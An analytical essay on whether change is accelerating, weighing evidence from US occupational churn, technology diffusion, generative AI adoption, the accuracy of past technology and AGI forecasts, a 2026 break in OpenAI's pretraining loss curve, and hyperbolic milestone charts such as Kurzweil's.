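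A defender of Rosa could reply that 20 broad groups hide changes within occupations. An accountant who used a paper ledger in 1980 and a spreadsheet in 2000 stayed in the same group, though the work was very different. But the groups also hide changes in earlier decades, such as when a farmer replaced horses with a tractor. Deming and colleagues point out that churn also leaves out the disruption of moving to a town, which most people who left farming had to do to find other work. Some tasks have also changed very little. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Gordon discusses, thinks workers brought from the 14th century to the present could do many of today's service jobs, such as cooking and cleaning, with very little training.

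The calm may have ended. Deming and colleagues found that churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but when they extended the period to 2022, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, while jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5% in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.

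Part of this jump arises because the original period covers nine years and the extended one twelve. If jobs had kept shifting in the same direction at the same pace, the longer period would still have produced a third more churn. Extending the period to 2024, using a different survey, gave only slightly more churn despite the two added years. Deming and colleagues also say that they cannot yet separate a lasting change from the effects of the pandemic. Generative AI can explain little of the increase up to 2022, because ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year.

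### Do new technologies spread faster?

The best evidence for acceleration is that new technologies reach people sooner than they used to. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated the time between invention and adoption for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. The lag averaged 45 years but was shorter for newer technologies. It was more than a century for steam and motor ships, about fifteen years for personal computers and less than ten for the internet.

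Data that end in 2003 exaggerate this trend somewhat. Nobody could have observed a lag of more than 20 years for a technology invented in 1983, because the countries that took longer had not adopted it yet. This matters less for the internet, which had reached nearly every country by 2003.

An average over 166 countries can also fall without any change in the richest ones. Much of the decline came from poorer countries, which once waited generations for new machines and now get them soon after everyone else. The stability span may have shortened for people there. The figures are much weaker evidence about the United States, where many of the technologies first came into use.

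Adoption lags don't measure how much a technology changes people's lives either. A country could adopt video recorders within five years of their invention and take forty to bring running water to most homes, yet running water would change daily life far more. Comin and Hobijn's claim that new technologies now arrive sooner is therefore compatible with Gordon's claim that those arriving after 1970 changed daily life less.

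### The race to 50 million users

Popular accounts rely on the simpler comparison that Rosa reports, in which radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users and the internet only four. Hannemyr (2003), in *The Internet as Hyperbole*, traced these figures to a graph in a 1997 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The graph implied that only 28% of Americans used radio in 1960, when almost every household had a radio. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce turned the graph into the comparison people now repeat, and journalists and politicians on both sides of the Atlantic began using it within months.

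Hannemyr rebuilt the comparison from American census data and other surveys, timing each technology from the year it became established for public use: 1878 for the telephone, 1920 for radio, 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet.

| Technology | American users after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0.6 million | 0.9 million |
| Radio | 17 million | 56 million |
| Television | 16 million | 80 million |
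| Internet | 6 million | 79 million |

The telephone took about 43 years to reach 50 million people, while radio, television and the internet each took under ten. As a share of the population, the internet spread more slowly than radio and television, because there were more Americans by the 1990s.

The choice of starting date strongly affects such charts. The Department of Commerce counted the internet from 1993, when a popular web browser appeared, although Americans had been able to buy internet access since 1989 and universities had used the network for longer. Engineers had also worked on television for decades before 1945, and counting those years would make television look much slower.

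The department also compared different populations, using American figures for radio and television but a worldwide figure for the internet. Fifty million people were about 40% of Americans in 1930 but less than 1% of the world's population in 1997, so that number was much easier for the internet to reach.

Later versions of the chart add apps and online services, which are even less comparable. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its launch, partly because it runs on infrastructure that people had spent more than a century building. Its users already had electricity, internet connections and phones or computers, and they could try it for free. A television in the late 1940s cost several weeks' wages and was useless until someone had built a transmitter nearby.

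The definition of a user varies too. Hannemyr counted everyone in a household with a television, including people who never watched it, whereas an app's owner may count anyone who opens it once in a month.

### The spread of generative AI

Better surveys still show that generative AI has spread unusually fast. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which surveys Americans aged 18 to 64, found that 60.8% used generative AI in August 2026 and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. The tracker estimates that generative AI took about a third as long as personal computers to reach this level of use at work. This comparison favours AI for the same reason as the ChatGPT figure, since employers had to buy a computer for each desk but can often give workers AI on computers they already have.

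Use of generative AI at work has not risen steadily. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported from the same tracker that 40.7% of workers used it in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. The August figure fell back to the November level, although a single reading could be a fluke.

However, people who use AI are using it more often. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that the share of adults using it at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

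As with television, the result depends on who counts as a user. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports 57% from a June 2025 government survey, but this is the share of adults who said anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, but this includes businesses with a single subscription as well as those that have reorganised all their work.

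Hours of use are a better guide to how much working life has changed. In August 2026, workers spent 5.3% of their hours using generative AI, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. It saved them an estimated 2.1% of their time, or about 50 minutes. Both averages include workers who never use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use as "widespread but shallow". People use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it.

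### Can institutions keep the pace down?

Electricity also took decades to change most people's work. Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, yet Deming and colleagues note that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899 and that factories had electrified only half their capacity by the early 1920s. Steam-powered factories had crowded their machines around heavy driveshafts. To get the full benefit of electric motors, owners had to spread the machines out along a production line, which often required a new building.

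Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect something similar now. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited less by its abilities than by how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and the need to check that drugs are safe. They don't think this limit is permanent, and they want researchers to work out how to test drugs faster. Two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI can take decades to come into use where mistakes would be dangerous.

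Kapoor and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They attribute it to many heads of AI companies and even to some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI down because they expect nothing else to limit its effects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more moderate case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicting that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten. He accepted that experiments and human institutions would slow progress at first. But he argued that many trials take so long because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Regulators can approve a very effective treatment quickly, as they did with the first Covid vaccines.

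The two sides disagree about whether AI can do the reorganising itself. Electric motors could not redesign factories, so factory owners had to learn how. An AI system might plan the new factory, write its software and train its staff. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower ones. Programming has already changed within a few years at the leading AI companies. These companies understand the technology, and they can test most code within minutes without a regulator's approval.

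A hospital, court or school has fewer of these advantages. However good its plan, a new hospital needs planning permission, builders and the trust of patients, and better design can't shorten the five years needed to observe a drug's effects over five years. AI would have to persuade people to change the rules, or people would have to give it the power to change them. Neither has happened on a large scale, but two hours of use a week is too little to show how institutions would respond to far more capable systems.

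### A span that shortened and then lengthened

The American record does not fit a stability span that has shrunk steadily since the Neolithic. Homes and the mix of occupations changed fastest around the middle of the 20th century and more slowly for several decades after 1970, so for these parts of life the span was probably longer in 2000 than in 1950.

Rosa accepts that social acceleration comes in waves, with temporary reversals. But he can't easily treat the decades after 1970 as a reversal, because they include the years in which he thinks change became faster than ever. To support that view, he would need evidence from parts of life that the figures for jobs and productivity leave out, such as friendships or political loyalties.

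Other countries changed fastest at other times. A review of Gordon's book in Books and Ideas notes that western Europe and Japan modernised mostly between 1950 and 1975, using inventions the United States had developed earlier. In China, about 70% of workers farmed in 1978 and less than a quarter do now. The United States took from 1880 to 1970 for a similar shift, so in this respect the stability span was shorter for Chinese families than it had ever been for American ones.

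In the United States the span may now be shortening again. The rise in churn since 2019 and the rapid spread of AI both suggest this, but the pandemic caused some of that churn, and most people still use AI for only a small part of their work. Data for the full decade from 2020 to 2030 should make this clearer. To match the middle of the 20th century, Americans would have to change occupations over that decade about as fast as they did when they were leaving farms and railways.

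## How far ahead technology forecasts have held, from the 1960s to AI in 2026

Dated forecasts test the forecast horizon directly, because anyone can score them once the date has passed. A famous set comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. They were looking 33 years ahead, about as far as Harari's medieval Europeans and Chinese.

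### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate forecasts by Kahn and Wiener on a five-point scale. The top grade was for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and the bottom grade was for one that made the judge wonder what the pair had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% did. The judges gave their highest ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers, and their lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap ground-based missile defence.

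Albright also sorted Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were right in computing and communications, compared with less than half in every other field, even though computing was changing extremely fast. Albright attributes this accuracy to sustained trends in computing. Falling costs brought in more users and developers, who improved the technology and lowered its costs further.

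In most other fields, Kahn and Wiener expected too much change. The economist John Kay points out that we don't light cities with artificial moons or live in undersea colonies, and that the fabrics we wear have hardly changed. If accelerating change had caused their forecasts to fail, Kahn and Wiener should mostly have expected too little change.

A score of 45% is hard to judge. A forecast that nothing on the list would happen would have been right about 55% of the time, slightly more often than the list as a whole. The list did far better in computing and communications. But the comparison is unfair, because Kahn and Wiener had to think of the inventions first, and a random list of imaginable inventions would probably have scored much lower. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, which would have been a better comparison. Many forecasts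 were also so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had come true.

However, Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but decided they didn't because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. The odds they gave for these imply a chance of up to 83%, so they must have thought the hundred on the first list were even more likely.

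They were more cautious elsewhere in the book, writing that uncertainty is usually very great in any study looking more than five or ten years ahead. That is close to the "few years" people give for the predictability horizon today. They also thought broad trends could be foreseen much further ahead than particular events, such as the next morning's headlines.

### How errors grow with distance

The 1967 list shows how well one pair of forecasters did over one length of time. In a 2016 study of 53 technologies, including transistors and solar panels, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how errors grow as forecasts look further ahead. For each past year, they projected a technology's cost from its trend over the preceding years, then compared the projection with the actual cost later on.

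They treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk around a steady trend. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data, the typical error τ years ahead is proportional to

√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from random shocks after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it matters more as the forecast reaches further ahead. With five years of data, the typical error is about three times as large for a forecast five years ahead as for one year ahead, five times as large for ten years and nine times as large for twenty.

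This formula does not include the speed of improvement. A technology that halves in cost every two years is as predictable as one that takes twenty, if both stray equally far from their trends. But Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were usually more erratic too. This gives the popular argument some support, although people have foreseen a good deal about computing, which is a fast-moving field.

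None of this can show whether the forecast horizon has shrunk over centuries, because few forecasts before the 1960s were clear enough to score. There has been time for only one full test of forecasts that look as far ahead as Kahn and Wiener's, since a similar list drawn up in 2000 can't be fully scored until 2033. A fair comparison would also need lists that were equally bold and detailed.

The date set by one older forecast has already passed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to a "Law of Acceleration". In 1909 he concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which is the same last step that the shrinking-horizon argument takes.

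### Human-level AI, always about twenty years away

Forecasts of human-level AI let us follow one question for longer. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a person's. Most commonly, that date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates contradicted one another and looked no different from non-experts' dates or from earlier dates that had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

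In these records, the expected wait did not shrink as the decades passed. In 2012 that was a good reason to distrust any particular date, but it is weak evidence about forecasts made in 2026, when forecasters have far more capable systems to study.

Some early predictions came true late. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would be able to pass for a person in at least 30% of five-minute conversations. In 2025, 25 years after Turing's date, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of such conversations. Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years had not come true by 2023, when the thirty years ended, but the latest date he thought likely, 2030, is still to come.

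### AI mathematics arrived early

More recent forecasters made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about long-term dangers and shorter-term questions that bear on them. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the 169 participants as a mix of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Only 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by then, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

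Both groups underestimated AI in mathematics. When asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, superforecasters gave a median date of 2035 and experts gave 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI also achieved a score by mid-2025 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, that superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%.

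The Olympiad forecasts had to be more specific than the 1967 forecasts for computing, so the apparent shrinking of the horizon from 33 years to less than three does not compare like with like. Kahn and Wiener predicted that businesses would use computers widely by 2000, which could have come true at any time in those 33 years. The Olympiad forecasters had to say when a machine would pass one particular test. A participant who had said only that AI would probably pass it by 2035 would have been right.

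The same participants expected too much of some other technologies. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would become cheaper than it did, and that machines would capture more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Errors in both directions show that technology is hard to forecast. They would show acceleration only if forecasters consistently underestimated progress in a representative set of fields.

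In AI mathematics, the underestimates do reflect a real burst of progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 models could solve almost no high-school competition problems. After the Olympiad gold of 2025, models began solving open research problems in early 2026. That autumn, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

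### Reliable trends and surprising milestones

Forecasters have often done better with trend lines than with milestones. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chips stayed close to that pace for about four decades. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similarly steady trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

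But forecasters cannot tell from a reliable trend what a machine will be able to do at each point on it. Someone who knew exactly how many components a chip would have in 2007 could still have failed to predict the smartphone. When OpenAI published a curve of its models' progress in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the curve's scale (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

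Forecasts based on trends can also be too optimistic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario from 2025, had projected tasks more than a hundred times as long as those the companies' systems could complete. Extrapolations from test scores were too high by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Work inside a company is messier than a test, so a forecast could be right about test scores and still be wrong about the work.

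### A break in the trend in 2026

The best evidence for a recent acceleration in AI comes from a curve from OpenAI. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) so that AI companies could agree on safety standards. The curve shows how well each model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text.

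Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better.

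overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5, released in 2022, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4, released in 2023, about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing the groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, these values mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a chance of 37%, 40% and 47%.

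In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham analysed log-perplexity figures for 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate, compared with just under one at the later rate.

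The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead, because each reduction in loss usually takes more computing power than the last. A forecast that extended the old trend at the start of 2026 would have been badly wrong within months, even though the trend had held for more than three years.

Extending the new line would be risky too. If log-perplexity fell from 0.7 by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in four and a half years, and the model would then predict every token of unseen code with certainty. That is impossible because programmers make choices that nobody can foresee, so the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Two straight lines with one break between them also look more like the steps described earlier than like a hyperbola.

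### How much of the break is acceleration?

The choice of interval matters here, as it does for Neolithic pottery, because the fitted lines look very different over different periods. From late 2022 to late 2026 as a whole, they fall by an average of about 0.05 a year, only twice the rate before the break.

Some of the contrast may come from the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI says the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. Between GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was.

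More seriously, the curve leaves out much of what made models better before 2026. GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored about the same on this measure but was far more capable. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from its successes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival company, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The break may therefore show that OpenAI's progress moved back to pretraining, as well as speeding up.

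Broader measures of ability suggest a smaller, earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no speed-up on a measure based on unusual programming tasks, in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

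Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor a second index shows a break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer answers. A model might predict the next token much better than its rivals but still gain less from thinking at length.

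Another objection is that the break is real but may not last. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If that is the whole explanation, progress should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if AI systems are themselves speeding up the research, progress should stay fast or get faster. The models of 2027 will help show which explanation is right.

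Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because its researchers used AI. But the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when AI was not yet good enough to be the cause. Anthropic's later speedup might have the same cause as OpenAI's, reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would have reached Anthropic about a year later.

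There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up since 2024, though the size of the acceleration depends on the measure and nobody has settled its cause. This evidence comes from repeated measurements of one technology over a few years, so it would be equally strong if the stability span had been lengthening since the Neolithic.

### What informed people expected in November 2026

Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. On 25 November, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, would arrive before 2028. Two days later, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should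 do next*, a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
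| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of this disagreement arises because the forecasts concern different milestones, and Legg's is much easier to reach than the others. Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree, mainly about whether AI that improves AI software could set off runaway progress without more computer chips. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to conclude that this is likely soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate sharply afterwards.

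Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three links: better AI does more research, more research labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the second. He now expects automated research much sooner, yet thinks an intelligence explosion "could still go either way". Whether one happens is the same kind of question as whether φ is above 1 in the growth equation, but about AI alone.

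Patel bases much of his case on mathematics. He accepts Ord's criticism that AI is good at proofs but has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. He argues that this matters less for AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better and can test it to find out. Fisher and Severini argued in 2025 that disputes about how far AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on people's beliefs about the history of technology. Patel's change of mind is a partial counterexample, because it followed specific results over about three months.

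Legg's forecast has been much steadier. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was keeping his prediction for human-level AI, with a mean of 2028. If that date proves about right, he will have foreseen a highly disruptive technology some 17 years ahead, while its development was accelerating. But he might have been lucky, since 95 dated predictions were on record by 2012 and a few were bound to be close to the right year.

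Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions for 2027, so their disagreement can soon be tested. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

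## Lists of historical milestones whose gaps shrink towards the present

Forecasts that can be scored for accuracy cover only about sixty years, so people who argue that change has accelerated throughout history often use a milestone list, which dates the events its author judges most important. If the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present, the author concludes that change is speeding up, and may also calculate when the gaps will reach zero.

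### Henry Adams and the limit of thought

Henry Adams made an early calculation of this kind in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He used long phases of history instead of single events. He took the idea of phases from physics, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He assumed that thought in each phase moved at the square of its speed in the phase before, so each phase should last the square root of the previous one's length.

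Adams dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Descartes, from 1600 to 1900. Since it lasted 300 years, the Religious Phase before it should have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after it would last about the square root of 300, or seventeen and a half years, until 1917. An Ethereal Phase, in which people would think in terms of pure mathematics, would then last about four years and bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams wrote that if the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025.

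His arithmetic is right, apart from some rounding. The square root of 300 is 17.3, and the square root of that is 4.2. For the later date, the square root of 400 is 20, and the square root of that is about 4.5. Adding 20 and 4.5 years to 2000 gives the middle of 2024.

But the answer depends on the unit of time, because Adams took the square root of a number of years. If he had counted in months, the Mechanical Phase would have lasted 3,600 months, the Electric Phase 60 and the Ethereal Phase about eight, so thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay. Counting in decades would have given 1978. Adams also got an end date only because he stopped after the Ethereal Phase. If he had continued the series, the next phases would have lasted about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, getting ever closer to one year but never shorter.

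Adams did not insist on the date. He left physicists to assign the values, and he thought intellectual change might stop for a long period. In 1925, four years after his earlier limit, physicists began to work out quantum mechanics.

### How Kurzweil's chart works

The best-known milestone chart is "Countdown to Singularity", from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The social scientist Andrey Korotayev describes and reanalyses it in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). Each point on the chart is a milestone, plotted by how long ago it happened (horizontal axis) and how many years passed before the next one (vertical axis). In two versions, Kurzweil used logarithmic scales on both axes, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. In these versions, the points fall close to a straight line spanning billions of years.

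Kurzweil used a list by the physicist Theodore Modis for one of these versions. It has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, which Modis dated in years before 2000. The table shows the last nine, with the gaps calculated from his dates.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
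| Wheel, writing, first empires | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Renaissance, printing, New World | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

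In most rows the gap is about half the milestone's age. Whenever gaps are proportional to age, the points fall on a straight line on Kurzweil's chart.

Another physicist, Alexander Panov, presented his own list in Moscow in 2003. It has 20 events, which he called phase transitions. They begin with the origin of life and include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first cities, the beginning of the Middle Ages and the spread of steam power. The last combines the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991 with the globalisation of information.

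### Two nearly identical curves

Korotayev converted the gaps into rates. The Industrial Revolution, for example, came 125 years before the next milestone, so he counted the rate at that time as 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. He then looked for the curve that best fitted each list. Both turned out to be hyperbolas, where t is the year:

- Modis's list: 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones a year
- Panov's list: 1.886/(2027 − t) milestones a year

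The first formula gives a rate of about one milestone per thousand years in 29 CE and one per century in 1829, and the rate becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev shows that an exponential curve fits Modis's list badly, although Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the same two equations, but when they fitted the lists themselves, they got singularities in about 2058 (±18 years) for Modis's list and 2016 (±3 years) for Panov's. They warn that such dates depend heavily on where a list ends.

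Part of the difference arises because Bellina and colleagues mistakenly counted Modis's dates back from 2020 instead of 2000, which puts the internet in 2015 and the Industrial Revolution in 1795. Correcting the error moves every event 20 years earlier, and the singularity with them, to about 2038.

Their method also makes the date of the singularity depend on a single gap, because they force the curve through the last one. In Modis's list, the last gap is the 45 years between the nuclear age and the internet. If he had ended the list with the first popular personal computers, in about 1975, the gap would have been 25 years and the method would have put the singularity in about 1999.

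### Can recombination explain the curve?

Bellina and colleagues also offer a reason why milestones might really come faster. They build on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which people or organisms make new things by combining things that already exist. Someone with a sharp stone and a stick can make a spear, and the spear can then become part of something else. Three things can form seven combinations and ten things can form 1,023, if a single thing modified on its own counts as a combination.

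Most combinations are useless or hard to make, so Bellina and colleagues give a combination of i things a weight of α^i, where α is less than 1. With M things, the weights add up to about (1 + α)^M. Each new thing therefore multiplies the rate of invention by 1 + α, which they estimate at 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. If time is continuous, the rate ρ obeys

dρ/dt = βρ²

where β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α. This has the same form as the growth equation discussed earlier with φ = 2, so the solution is a hyperbola of the kind Korotayev fitted.

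The rate becomes infinite in the continuous model because people can combine a new thing with others as soon as it exists. In the discrete model they have to wait for the next step, say a year later. If people start with one thing and make every possible combination at each step, the total grows to 2, then 5, then 36, then about 69 billion. The next total has some 20 billion digits, but it and every later total are still finite. The discrete model therefore has no finite-time singularity, though its growth is so fast that a society following it would hardly notice the difference.

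Bellina and colleagues use a discrete version to forecast two more milestones on their dating of Modis's list, in about 2045 and 2065, and point out that the second comes after the continuous model's singularity in 2058. But each step in this version lasts until the next milestone, so the steps get shorter too. Each gap is about two thirds as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total. If the procedure continued for ever, infinitely many milestones would arrive before about 2103. The singularity disappears only if the steps have a minimum length, such as the time people need to learn how a new invention works.

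The model explains the milestones themselves less well. Modis's list includes an asteroid impact and the fall of Rome, neither of which is a component that anyone could combine with others. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that they allowed every combination because they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions.

They have a better case with US patents, because examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies it combines. The number of possible combinations rises exponentially with the number of codes. The number of patents did too, doubling with roughly every 16,600 additional codes. But a new patent does not automatically create a new code. The number of codes grew by a fairly steady amount each year until about 1980, so the number of patents grew exponentially over time, not hyperbolically. By 2020, with 160,586 codes in use, the model implied about 821 new patents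 for each new code.

Patents also differ from milestones in that the patent office records them as it grants them, so no later historian decides which ones were important enough to count. Changes in patent law and in companies' habits affect the total, but the record is no less complete for older patents. The number of patents grew only exponentially.

### Does the line always point to now?

In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum discussed Kurzweil's book in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. He noticed that the countdown chart stopped about thirty years before the present. Extending the line to the previous month implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Drum, who broadly agreed with Kurzweil, asked why the singularity was still forty years away.

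The technology writer Kevin Kelly took this further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that a graph of this kind will point to "now" whenever someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have shown the singularity happening in 1800. (Franklin had died in 1790, but someone else could have drawn it.)

Kelly is right about the graph. Its horizontal axis shows time before the present on a logarithmic scale, so the present lies infinitely far along it. Anyone who extends the line towards their own date will reach gaps of a week, then an hour, then a second.

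He is wrong if he means that every list of dates must give this result. For someone in 1800 with Modis's list, the last complete gap would have been the 314 years from 1461 to 1775. A hyperbola through that gap, with Korotayev's constant of 2.054, becomes infinite in about 2106. To get a date of 1800 instead, they would have had to add more events from their own century, such as American independence, the first balloon flights and the French Revolution. They might well have done so, but the result would then reflect how people choose milestones.

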